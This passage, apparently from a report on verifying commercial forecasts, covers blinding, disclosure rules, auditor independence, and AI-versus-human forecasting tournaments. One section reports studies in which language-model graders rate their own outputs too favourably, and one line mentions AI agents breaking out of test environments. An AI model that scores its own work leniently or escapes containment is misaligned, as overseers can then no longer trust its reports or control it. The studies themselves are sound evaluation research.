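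Forecasts can be blinded in the same way, by giving the resolver the question, the resolution rule and the evidence, but no probabilities. This is difficult if the seller has already published its forecasts. The seller can instead publish a hash commitment and reveal the forecast after the resolver has announced the outcome. For a question that needs judgment, such as whether an AI system caused a power cut, two people can decide separately and publish any disagreement. But blinding does not remove the conflict of interest. An AI developer's employee who has to decide whether the company's model caused an accident knows which answer the company would prefer, whatever the forecast was.

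### AI models that grade their own output

Many companies now use language models as graders, and these models tend to grade their own work leniently. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. To separate favouritism from quality, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. Telling the models who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly.

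This comparison cannot show who was right. A model that ranks a certain drug as best will recommend it and also give a high score to an answer that recommends it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) therefore used tasks that a computer can check. In one, 12 models judged whether programs would pass tests. Eight were significantly more likely to judge that a failing program would pass if they had written it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly twice as likely to do so, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely, although GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall. This may happen because a model that misses a bug when writing a program may miss it again when checking, but the score is inflated whatever the cause.

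The bias was weaker on a second checkable task, which tested whether answers followed simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Only two models showed a statistically significant bias there. A majority vote of five models from different companies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Other researchers think some of the reported bias is an artefact. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies counted how often a model preferred its own output, which makes a strong model look biased when it correctly prefers its own better answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge sets of story constraints picked from a shared list, so the choices carried no trace of writing style. The self-preference disappeared in blind judging but came back when the researchers labelled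 a set as the judging model's own, even if the label was false.

These results suggest that the risk depends on what the grader sees. A bare probability has no writing style, and a Brier score can be calculated without a grader once the outcome is known. The risk is greatest when an AI system must decide whether a vaguely worded forecast came true while reading supporting reasoning that it or a related model wrote. A seller can reduce the risk by hiding the forecasts from the resolver, using another company's model as the resolver, and having people check a random sample.

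### Trading profit and annualised returns

Trading profit is a poor measure of accuracy, although it is easy to understand and, on a public exchange, hard to fake. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov explain that profit also depends on when a trader buys and sells, how much the trader bets and how much risk the trader accepts. Suppose two traders each have $100,000 and both give an event a 60% chance, while a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents. One bets $1,000 and the other $50,000. If the event happens, the first gains 1% and the second 50%, although their identical forecasts have the same squared error of 0.16.

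A trader can make a large profit with no forecasting ability. Suppose a trader buys contracts at 97 cents on events that actually have a 97% chance, and puts all the money into the next contract after every win. The trader has a 54% chance of winning 20 times in a row, which would bring an 84% profit. The other 46% of traders who try this lose everything, and they are unlikely to publicize their results. The founder who turned $35 into $2 million may be a skilled forecaster, but the profit alone can't show that.

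Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also describe an experiment in which six leading language models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. The models' forecasting ability can hardly have differed that much between the two exchanges.

Profit still shows whether anyone could have made money from the forecasts after costs, which a Brier score doesn't. That matters to a customer who wants to trade, but one who wants to know the chance of a flood should ask for the probabilities.

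Annualising makes a short record look more impressive. It assumes that the same return repeats for a full year, with each gain reinvested. A gain of 10% in three months becomes 1.1⁴ − 1, or 46% a year, and a gain of 10% in one month becomes 214%. FutureSearch's real-money gain of 5.9% over about two months became 39.7% when annualised.

Annualising magnifies luck as much as skill. If chance could easily have made a three-month return 0% or 20% instead of 10%, the annualised figure could have been 0% or 107%. Sellers should report the actual return, the dates and the number of settled bets, and leave out the annualised figure until they have at least a year of results.

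### Unscorable forecasts

A Brier score requires a numerical probability, so it can't be computed for a rating such as "low". If a company rates many cases, outsiders can still check whether harm is more common among those it rated "high" than among those it rated "low". That tests discrimination but not calibration, because "low" could mean a harm rate of 1% or 10%. The company can make calibration testable by stating in advance what range each word covers, such as less than 1% within a year for "low". A developer that has rated only a handful of models would still have too few cases to score.

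Forecasts of one-off catastrophes can't be usefully scored, for a different reason. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance that an AI system will cause a global disaster by 2030, another gives 10%, and no disaster happens. The first forecaster gets the better Brier score, but the outcome is very weak evidence that the 1% forecast was better. It had a probability of 99% if the first forecaster was right and 90% if the second was, a ratio of 1.1 to 1. As Bosse and colleagues note, even telling a good 70% forecast from a bad 60% one takes many questions, and a one-off catastrophe provides only one. Forecasters can be tested on smaller, more frequent incidents, such as AI agents breaking out of a test environment, but success with those is only weak evidence that they can forecast the disaster.

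Some forecasts also change the outcome. If a developer announces a 30% chance that its model will help someone carry out an attack, and then adds safeguards or cancels the release, the attack may never happen. The forecast will then look too high even if it was correct and useful. The same happens when a sepsis alarm leads to early antibiotics, or a drought forecast leads people to pump less water. A forecast can also make its outcome more likely, as when a forecast that a bank will fail causes customers to withdraw their money.

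Hospitals can avoid the problem by running a tool silently, as two of the teams that tested Epic's second sepsis model did. This works only if withholding the forecast is acceptable, which it wouldn't be for a serious warning about an AI system. Collins and colleagues instead ask researchers to report which treatments patients received and how the analysis dealt with them. An AI developer could similarly give one probability of harm if it releases the model as it is and another if it adds a particular safeguard, then record what it did. Outsiders could score the forecast for the option the developer chose, but not the other one.

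## Writing the conflict-of-interest disclosure

Fair scoring helps readers little unless the seller explains how it was done and what the seller gains from a good score. In *Phorecaster 365*, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) describe a drug-sales forecasting system that their employers may sell. They name both employers, write that the connection "should be considered when interpreting the report", and say that no outside grant paid for the work. They also say that their results do not establish real-world accuracy. One version of the model had an average error of 5.52 units, against 7.96 to 9.10 for the others, but they exclude that result from any claim of accuracy because they tested that version on the data used to build it.

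This disclosure is better than most, but readers cannot check the remaining figures. The sales data are synthetic, and Kazemzadeh and Naderi do not release the data, the method used to generate them, or the code.

*The Nixtlaverse* (Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues, 2026) has just as clear a conflict of interest, since all 11 authors work for Nixtla, the company whose forecasting software it tests. But it uses public sales data and open code, so anyone who doubts a result can rerun it. Its one weak argument is that the software's wide adoption validates its design. Epic's first sepsis model was also widely adopted, yet it performed poorly when outside researchers tested it.

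A useful disclosure includes the seller's stake and the information outsiders need to check the record. Medicine has rules for both, but they are scattered across several documents, and some have no one to enforce them.

| Document | Who uses it | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' disclosure form | Each author of a paper | The journal can reject, correct or retract the paper |
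| TRIPOD+AI | Authors of prediction studies | A journal that requires the checklist can send the paper back |
| PROBAST+AI | People who review such studies | None, since it places no duty on authors |
| HTI-1 source attributes | Sellers of certified US record software | Loss of federal certification, until 28 December 2026 |
| Coalition for Health AI model card | Developers who choose to | None, unless a buyer insists on the card |

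### Journal rules and reporting checklists

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has a standard disclosure form with 13 questions. The first covers all support for the work itself. Most of the others go back three years and cover grants, royalties, consulting and speaking fees, travel, patents, board seats, shares and gifts. The last covers any other interest, financial or not.

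The form does not require amounts, so a founder who owns most of a company and an employee with a few share options can give the same answer to the question about shares. Yet a good result may be worth millions to the founder and almost nothing to the employee. The form is also designed for individuals, so it suits a paper with named authors better than a results page that a company publishes under its own name.

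Editors can punish authors who hide an interest, but they mostly rely on authors to report their own interests. In 2018 *The New York Times* and ProPublica reported that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, had received millions of dollars from companies and had failed to disclose company ties in dozens of papers. He resigned within days. The reporters could compare his papers with a federal database in which drug and device companies must list their payments to doctors, but no such database exists for people who sell forecasts.

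TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for prediction studies, has 27 main items, and item 18 covers openness in six parts:

- 18a: who funded the study, and what role the funders had
- 18b: conflicts of interest and financial disclosures for all authors
- 18c: where to find the study protocol, or a statement that there was none
- 18d: the registry and registration number, or a statement that nobody registered the study
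- 18e: whether the data are available
- 18f: whether the analysis code is available

An author can comply with the last four by answering "no" to each. This is deliberate, because a reporting guideline governs what authors tell readers, not how they run the study. A seller could follow every part of item 18 and still have a record that nobody can check, but readers would at least know that. Under item 22, which goes a little further, authors should describe the model in enough detail for others to use and evaluate it, and state any restrictions on access.

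Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge a study after it is done. They answer 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its testing, grouped under participants and data, predictors, outcomes, and analysis. They then rate the risk of bias in the test as low, high or unclear. None of the questions are about funding or ownership, so a founder's careful study can get a better rating than a careless one by outsiders. Groot and colleagues, for example, marked down the orthopaedic validations mainly for their methods, not for their shared authors.

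This separation is sensible because a stake is not a flaw in method. But a reviewer sees only the choices that the authors report. If a company tested four definitions of an outcome and reported only one, its study could still earn a good rating. The company's stake would be the reader's only reason to ask whether it had tested others.

### How completely researchers follow the rules

Collins, Whittle and colleagues (2024) examined 46 cancer studies in *Open science practices need substantial improvement in prognostic model studies in oncology using machine learning*. Statements about funding and conflicts of interest were common, but only one study had an available protocol and only one was registered. Two shared their data, while 21 offered it on request. Only 11 gave enough information for others to use their model.

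Researchers thus usually included the statements that took only a sentence to write and omitted the material that would have let others find errors. Some had good reason to withhold data, because patient records are confidential and hospitals may forbid their release, but confidentiality does not explain a missing protocol.

Reporting is also poor across the rest of the checklist. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (Heus and colleagues, 2018) found that a typical study adequately reported 44% of the items in the original TRIPOD guideline. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2022) found a figure of 39% for 152 machine-learning studies. Both papers came out before TRIPOD+AI, which may have improved reporting.

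Sellers' own documents are no more complete. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared the documentation of 12 Epic models with the combined requirements of 15 guidelines. The typical model's documents covered 39% of the items that applied. The documents nearly always gave the AUC and the intended use, but half or fewer reported an external validation. No company could reasonably be expected to meet every requirement in 15 guidelines, but external validation is a well-known one.

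### The US rule on source attributes

For a short time, US law required some of this information. Hospitals need certified record software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. From January 2025, companies that sold this software had to show users 31 "source attributes" of the predictive tools they supplied with it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These included who built the tool, who paid for it, what data it learned from, its known risks, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. According to ONC's official guidance, *Decision support interventions*, the duty also covered tools made by other companies if the seller supplied them as part of a certified product.

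The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) set the requirement in a 2023 rule known as HTI-1. It was the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft rule.

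One attribute was who had carried out any external test. HTI-1 did not require developers to arrange such a test, and a developer without one could mark the information as unavailable. Marking it unavailable would still help a buyer by showing that the only evidence came from the seller.

ONC has now repealed the requirement. In December 2025 it proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven more. One revision would "fully remove" the "model card" requirements, as the source attributes had come to be called, according to ONC's fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, with a few parts following on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. In it, ONC retreated on many of its proposals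 and removed only 14 criteria. But it still abolished the source attributes, as well as the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools and keep that work up to date, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, adds that cheaper certification will bring in more competitors, giving hospitals more choice.

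The point about clinicians is probably right, since a nurse responding to an alarm has no time to read about training data. But most public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters said the cards were meant for the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee these tools. How often doctors open a card is weak evidence of its usefulness to a purchasing committee. Competition does not replace the information either, because a hospital with more tools to choose from has more claims to compare. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers all the changes in HTI-5, so it does not measure the cost of the cards alone. Many of the tools also fall outside the FDA's device review.

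From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its contract, as buyers of other forecasts have always had to do for similar information.

### Voluntary model cards

Model cards are older than HTI-1. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, as short documents that describe what a machine-learning model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has since published a template for medical tools, where developers enter the intended use, known risks and biases, funding source, training data and test results.

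The template suits a seller of forecasts fairly well, and shared headings make products much easier to compare. But the developer fills in the card, and the coalition designed it partly to help developers comply with HTI-1, so developers lose that reason to use it if the rule is removed. In a February letter defending the federal requirement, the California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels, but food companies must list sugar content even when it is high. A developer with a voluntary card can leave out a bad test result, and a buyer may not notice.

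A model card also describes a product at one point in time. A forecaster that changes its language model every few months needs a dated card for each version, and its ledger should show which version made each forecast. Otherwise the card may describe the current version while the record comes from an older one.

### Experiments on disclosure

These rules assume that people make better decisions when they know about a conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found the opposite in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The students saw each jar briefly from a distance and received advice from other students, who had examined it closely.

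| What the advisers earned money for | Did the estimators know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $16.48 |
| High estimates | No | $20.16 |
| High estimates | Yes | $24.16 |

The student estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset their advisers' extra exaggeration. Their estimates were less accurate than those of students who didn't know, and their advisers earned more.

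Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount their advice, or because they felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. Either explanation could apply to a founder who writes "I own this company" and then feels entitled to choose the most flattering baseline.

However, the student advisers had no reputation to protect, and they could raise their suggestions after learning that the estimators would know about the conflict of interest. A seller that has already locked its forecasts and scoring rule has far less room to exaggerate. The experiment is therefore a stronger warning about disclosures in a sales pitch than about those attached to a complete ledger of forecasts.

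In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. They randomly varied the quality of each trial and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, a government agency) or no funder. When the summary named a company, the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about a third lower than when it named no funder, and about half as high as when it named the NIH.

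The doctors did notice quality. Their odds of being willing to prescribe were about three times as high after a rigorous trial as after a middling one. But they discounted company-funded trials by about the same amount whether the trial was rigorous or poor. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, objected in an editorial that readers should judge a trial by its design and data. A doctor might reply that a short summary cannot show which outcomes the company left out, so some discount is reasonable even for a trial that looks rigorous. A careful seller may therefore lose as much trust as a careless rival by plainly stating its ownership, and it can gain more by showing how it ran the test.

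Disclosure made no detectable difference in a larger experiment with real papers, reported in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John and colleagues, 2019). Over more than three years, 838 reviewers for the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* assessed 1,480 manuscripts, and a random half of the reviewers also received the authors' disclosures. The average quality rating on a five-point scale was 2.74 with the disclosures and 2.70 without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. When authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who knew about it rated the papers slightly higher than reviewers who didn't, but this difference could also be chance.

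The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. The doctors had a short summary with a single line about funding, while the reviewers had a whole paper and could judge its methods for themselves. The reviewers' disclosures were also full forms, in which a relevant payment may be listed among many trivial ones. The papers with conflicts may have been as good as the rest, leaving the reviewers nothing to correct. But if some were biased, the forms did not help reviewers find them.

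### When disclosure helps

The best argument for disclosure is that it lets researchers measure bias across many studies, even if a reader cannot detect it in one. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely to report favourable results if the manufacturer had sponsored them. They could calculate that figure only because studies had named their sponsors. If forecasting companies stated who resolved their questions, researchers could eventually test whether companies that resolve their own questions get better scores.

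Requiring disclosure can also lead people to avoid conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers accept or refuse a conflict. More advisers refused when they would have to disclose it, so that they could truthfully say they had none. A founder cannot easily stop owning the company, but can avoid betting on its forecasts and can pay an outsider to resolve the forecast questions. Giving each avoidable conflict its own line in the disclosure gives the founder a reason to avoid it.

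Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that people sometimes followed advice more after an adviser disclosed a conflict, even though they trusted it less. They felt pressure to comply because refusing would seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. This pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A written disclosure on a results page therefore works better than a founder's admission during a sales call.

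A stake shows which way a figure might be wrong, but not by how much. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from Medicare, which is testing AI systems that decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The companies that run them are paid partly from the money that denials save, which gives them a reason to deny too many requests. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the total to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This doesn't prove that the payment caused the problem, since a cautious system would also send many sound requests to a human. But readers need the review records to see how often the AI's first answer changed, because a statement about fees can't show that.

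### A model disclosure

The draft below is for an imaginary founder whose company sells forecasts of costly events. The right-hand column gives the closest clinical item.

| Subject | Draft text | Clinical item |
|---|---|---|
| The stake | I founded the company that sells these forecasts, own 60% of it and receive a salary. All its revenue comes from subscriptions, and it is seeking investors this year. Neither I nor the company bets on the events we forecast. | Journal editors' form, questions on shares and other interests; TRIPOD+AI 18b |
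| Who paid | The company paid for this evaluation, and I approved the text. | Journal editors' form, question 1; TRIPOD+AI 18a |
| Who chose the questions | Our staff wrote all 1,240 questions. We placed them in a public archive on 5 January 2026, with the deadlines and scoring rule, before making any forecasts. | TRIPOD+AI 18c and 18d |
| Who resolved them | Two freelancers, whom we paid by the hour, resolved the questions separately without seeing our forecasts. We list the 31 questions on which they disagreed. | TRIPOD+AI 8b and 8c; PROBAST+AI question on blinding |
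| Forecasts left out | We cancelled 38 questions because the official source stopped publishing. Our Brier score on the other 1,202 is 0.092. It would be 0.120 if every cancelled forecast had been as wrong as possible. We ran no other accounts. | TRIPOD+AI 20a, on how many participants entered the study and what happened to them |
| Data withheld | Our public ledger contains every forecast and outcome. We do not release the model or its instructions, because competitors could copy them. | TRIPOD+AI 18e and 18f |
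| The right to check | Anyone may rescore the ledger. Any customer may test the system on new questions and publish the results without our permission. Nobody outside the company has done so yet. | TRIPOD+AI 22; HTI-1 attribute on who ran external tests |

Some of the draft goes beyond the clinical rules. The journal editors' form would not require the founder to state the "60%" figure. TRIPOD+AI covers how researchers selected patients and defined the outcome, but not whether the person making those choices would profit from the result. It also has no item on parallel accounts, because a hospital cannot easily treat the same patients ten times and report the best attempt.

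Sellers will be most tempted to shorten the line on omitted forecasts, to "we excluded a small number of invalid questions". The number matters because, as the two Brier scores show, the missing 3% of questions would raise the score by nearly a third in the worst case. The true effect is probably much smaller, and readers can use the ledger to check whether the cancelled forecasts were unusually bold.

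The customer contract also needs to include the right to check. Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results, through terms often called DeWitt clauses. They are named after the computer scientist David DeWitt, whose published tests in the 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. If a company's terms of service contain such a clause, customers do not have permission to publish their checks, even if the company's website praises openness.

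The draft also avoids the word "validated". Collins and colleagues say that calling a model validated just because someone has run a validation study is unhelpful and arguably misleading, since many models perform poorly in those studies. A seller should say who ran the test, which events it covered, and what the result was.

Few people will read the whole table, and the headline score is often quoted without it. Wherever the score appears, the seller can put a short disclosure beside it, such as "Our own evaluation of forecasts we sell; 38 of 1,240 questions excluded".

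An AI developer that rates the danger of its own model could use most of the same lines. Instead of saying who chose the questions, it would say who defined "low risk" and whether they did so before seeing the test results. It should also say whether the people who gave the rating had the power to delay the release and whether they own shares in the company. Its line on withheld data will often be longer, sometimes for good reason, because a full account of how a model could help an attacker might itself help one. In that case, the developer can name an outside organisation that saw the unedited evidence and say whether that organisation was free to publish any disagreement.

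## Arranging an independent check

The founder in the model disclosure admits that nobody outside the company has tested its forecasts. The founder could hire a tester, but a tester whom the founder picks and pays also has a conflict of interest, because it could lose the next job if its report is unfavourable. The value of a check depends on five things.

| Question | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
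|---|---|---|
| Who picks the checker? | The seller | Customers, or a random draw |
| Who pays? | The seller, at a price it negotiates | A common fund, at a fixed fee |
| What does the checker see? | Forecasts that the seller selected | The whole ledger, including forecasts sold to customers |
| Who may publish? | The seller | The checker, whatever the result |
| Who owns the test? | The seller, which writes the questions and the scoring rule | Someone who sells no forecasts |

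One flaw in the arrangement can make the check unreliable, even if the rest is sound. Suppose customers choose a university team and pay it a fixed fee, but the team sees only 50 forecasts that the seller selected. The score it reports will be misleading, even if the team is honest. If the team sees every forecast but needs the seller's permission to publish, outsiders will probably see only favorable results.

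### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest controlled evidence on how to choose and pay a checker comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. To keep auditors honest, the state made them get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and could withdraw their certificates for false reports. Yet a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), when a proper audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000, so the cheapest auditors were very unlikely to have taken all the measurements.

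Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
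- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often by entering a figure just below it. Under the new rules, the rate was 23 percentage points lower. For particulates (soot and dust), the old audits cited only 7% of plants for violations, although 59% were breaking the law, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013).

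Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both sets of rules in the same year reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an article by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, reports a 28% fall, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

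The experiment has important limits as a guide for forecasting. The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the randomized comparison can't show which rule produced the results. They argue that the rules depend on one another, because a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still attract business if auditors weren't randomly assigned. The old system was also so corrupt that almost any serious reform might have helped, and a trade with more honest checkers would have less to gain from reform.

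Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price. A small forecasting company can likewise pay for its own check and need not find a charity to fund it. But it should give up the choice of checker and agree on the fee before anyone knows the result.

Forecasting companies could copy most of the package. An industry group could collect the same fee from every seller, pick a checker at random and have a second person resolve a random fifth of the questions again. This would catch large-scale dishonesty more easily than small favours. If the checker had wrongly resolved 20 questions in the seller's favour, the second person would have about a 1% chance of missing all of them. With only three, the chance would be about half (0.8³ = 0.51).

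Forecast sellers could not copy the legal duty to submit an audit, so a company with a bad record can decline to take part. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure. Even so, about three in ten plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them.

### Hospitals, assurance laboratories and contracts

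A hospital that tests a tool on its own patients does well on most of the five questions. It has every score and every outcome, and it wants to know whether the tool works. The Michigan researchers found the faults in Epic's first sepsis model this way. But many hospitals do not test their tools. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models, and 61% of those had checked accuracy on their own data. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to have checked. Small hospitals also have too few patients to test predictions of rare complications.

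*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed that laboratories with access to records from many hospitals test tools and publish the results, so that each hospital would not have to start from nothing. Its coauthors included Suchi Saria, the founder of Bayesian Health, and officials from the FDA and ONC. Microsoft, Google and several large hospital systems are members of the Coalition for Health AI, which took up the plan.

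Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that large companies and hospitals could end up judging the products of smaller competitors. The coalition's draft rules required laboratories to disclose their commercial ties to developers. Hospitals would then know which results to doubt, but the ties would remain. If developers could choose and pay their laboratory, the laboratories would have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. But the supporters are right that the people with enough patient records and expertise to run these tests mostly work for organisations that build or buy such tools.

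In 2026, no one is required to use the laboratories. Federal requirements have loosened, since ONC's October rule abolishes even the duty to tell users who ran an external test. A hospital that wants independent evidence still has to run the test itself, find a published one or require one in its contract.

The law gives hospitals more help with publication. Contracts for record software used to contain "gag clauses" that stopped customers from discussing its faults. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 bars sellers of certified record software from restricting what customers say about matters such as its usability, its security and their experience of using it. Congress passed that ban, so ONC cannot repeal it. But the ban doesn't cover a company that sells only forecasts, so whether its customers can publish depends on their contract.

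### ForecastBench and the parity dispute

Forecasters can be checked independently in public contests, much as clinical prediction tools can be tested in hospitals. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs one such contest, ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions, half from betting markets and forecasting platforms and half generated from databases. Entrants submit forecasts before the outcomes are known, and the institute scores them and publishes the data and code.

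In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from the start-up Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions from markets and platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives as the main caveat that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. They and the AI systems therefore answered different questions, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

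Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the finding eight days later in *Not So Fast*. The company objected that the institute had compared improving machines with a two-year-old snapshot of people who worked largely alone, whereas its superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. It added that AI systems had not equalled superforecasters in its own client work.

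The first objection is sound, and the institute had conceded much of it. The evidence from client work is much weaker. Good Judgment calls it a small sample and publishes no figures, so nobody outside the company can check it. The company would also lose business if customers believed that a cheap AI system was as good as its staff, so results that only it has seen deserve little weight. Its argument about the old baseline should not be dismissed for this reason, because anyone can verify it.

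ForecastBench's data are public, so an outsider could rescore it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with market prices on the same questions. It found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market.

Dominus describes the market price used in the scoring as the one the forecasters were shown, but it was the price on the deadline. The forecasters could see only a price from ten days earlier, which was less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077. The test was therefore a little harsher than Dominus's description suggests. In a simpler comparison with the older price, three-quarters of the 273 systems on the leaderboard did no better than if they had copied it.

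The market price accounts for most of the skill of simpler systems. ForecastBench ran its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. On a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 points, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so giving prices to AI systems doesn't make the contest unfair. But a customer whose question has no betting market should not expect the accuracy on the leaderboard.

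The scores also change over time because the institute recalculates the scale as new questions resolve. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. A seller that compares its score from one month with a rival's from another may mislead readers even if it reports both accurately.

### Metaculus's live tournaments

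Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, as its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes. In spring 2026, 173 bots, 65 of them Metaculus's own, received a new question every two hours and had an hour and a half to answer it. Ten professional forecasters answered about a third of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

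Metaculus then compared the Pros with a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros had not answered. If it had chosen the team by results on the shared questions, it would have favoured bots that happened to be lucky on them.

The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros'. For example, if an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 66%, the bots score −9.5 on that question. Wilson gives the averages for each season:

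| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The Pros' lead almost disappeared within a year. Good Judgment's July article quotes Metaculus as saying that the Pros led "by a large margin", which was true of the earlier seasons but not of the two in 2026. The team result still doesn't guarantee anything to a customer who buys forecasts from a single company. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

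Metaculus has its own stake in the result. The page for Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) also links to the company's services, which include private forecasting sites and its Pro Forecasters. A finding that people still beat machines would help Metaculus sell the Pros' services. Metaculus has nevertheless reported the narrowing gap in its headlines, and the tournament's design leaves it little room to favour either side once the forecasts are in, although it does write and resolve the questions.

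### Forecasts that never enter a tournament

A good tournament result shows that a company can forecast well. It does not verify the forecasts the company sells.

The system a company enters in a tournament may differ from the product it sells. Metaculus let bot makers change their bots during the season, and the winning bot in spring was not open source. A company could enter a version that uses ten times as much computing per question as its customers' version, and nobody outside the company would know.

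Tournament questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, also have to resolve within a few months from public sources. But a customer may want to know whether a private supplier will fail within three years. That forecast calls for different information and can't be scored until much later.

Companies can also enter more than once and advertise only their best placing. Preseen entered two bots under its own name in spring, and they came second and fifth. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote that good placings in another Metaculus contest were more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

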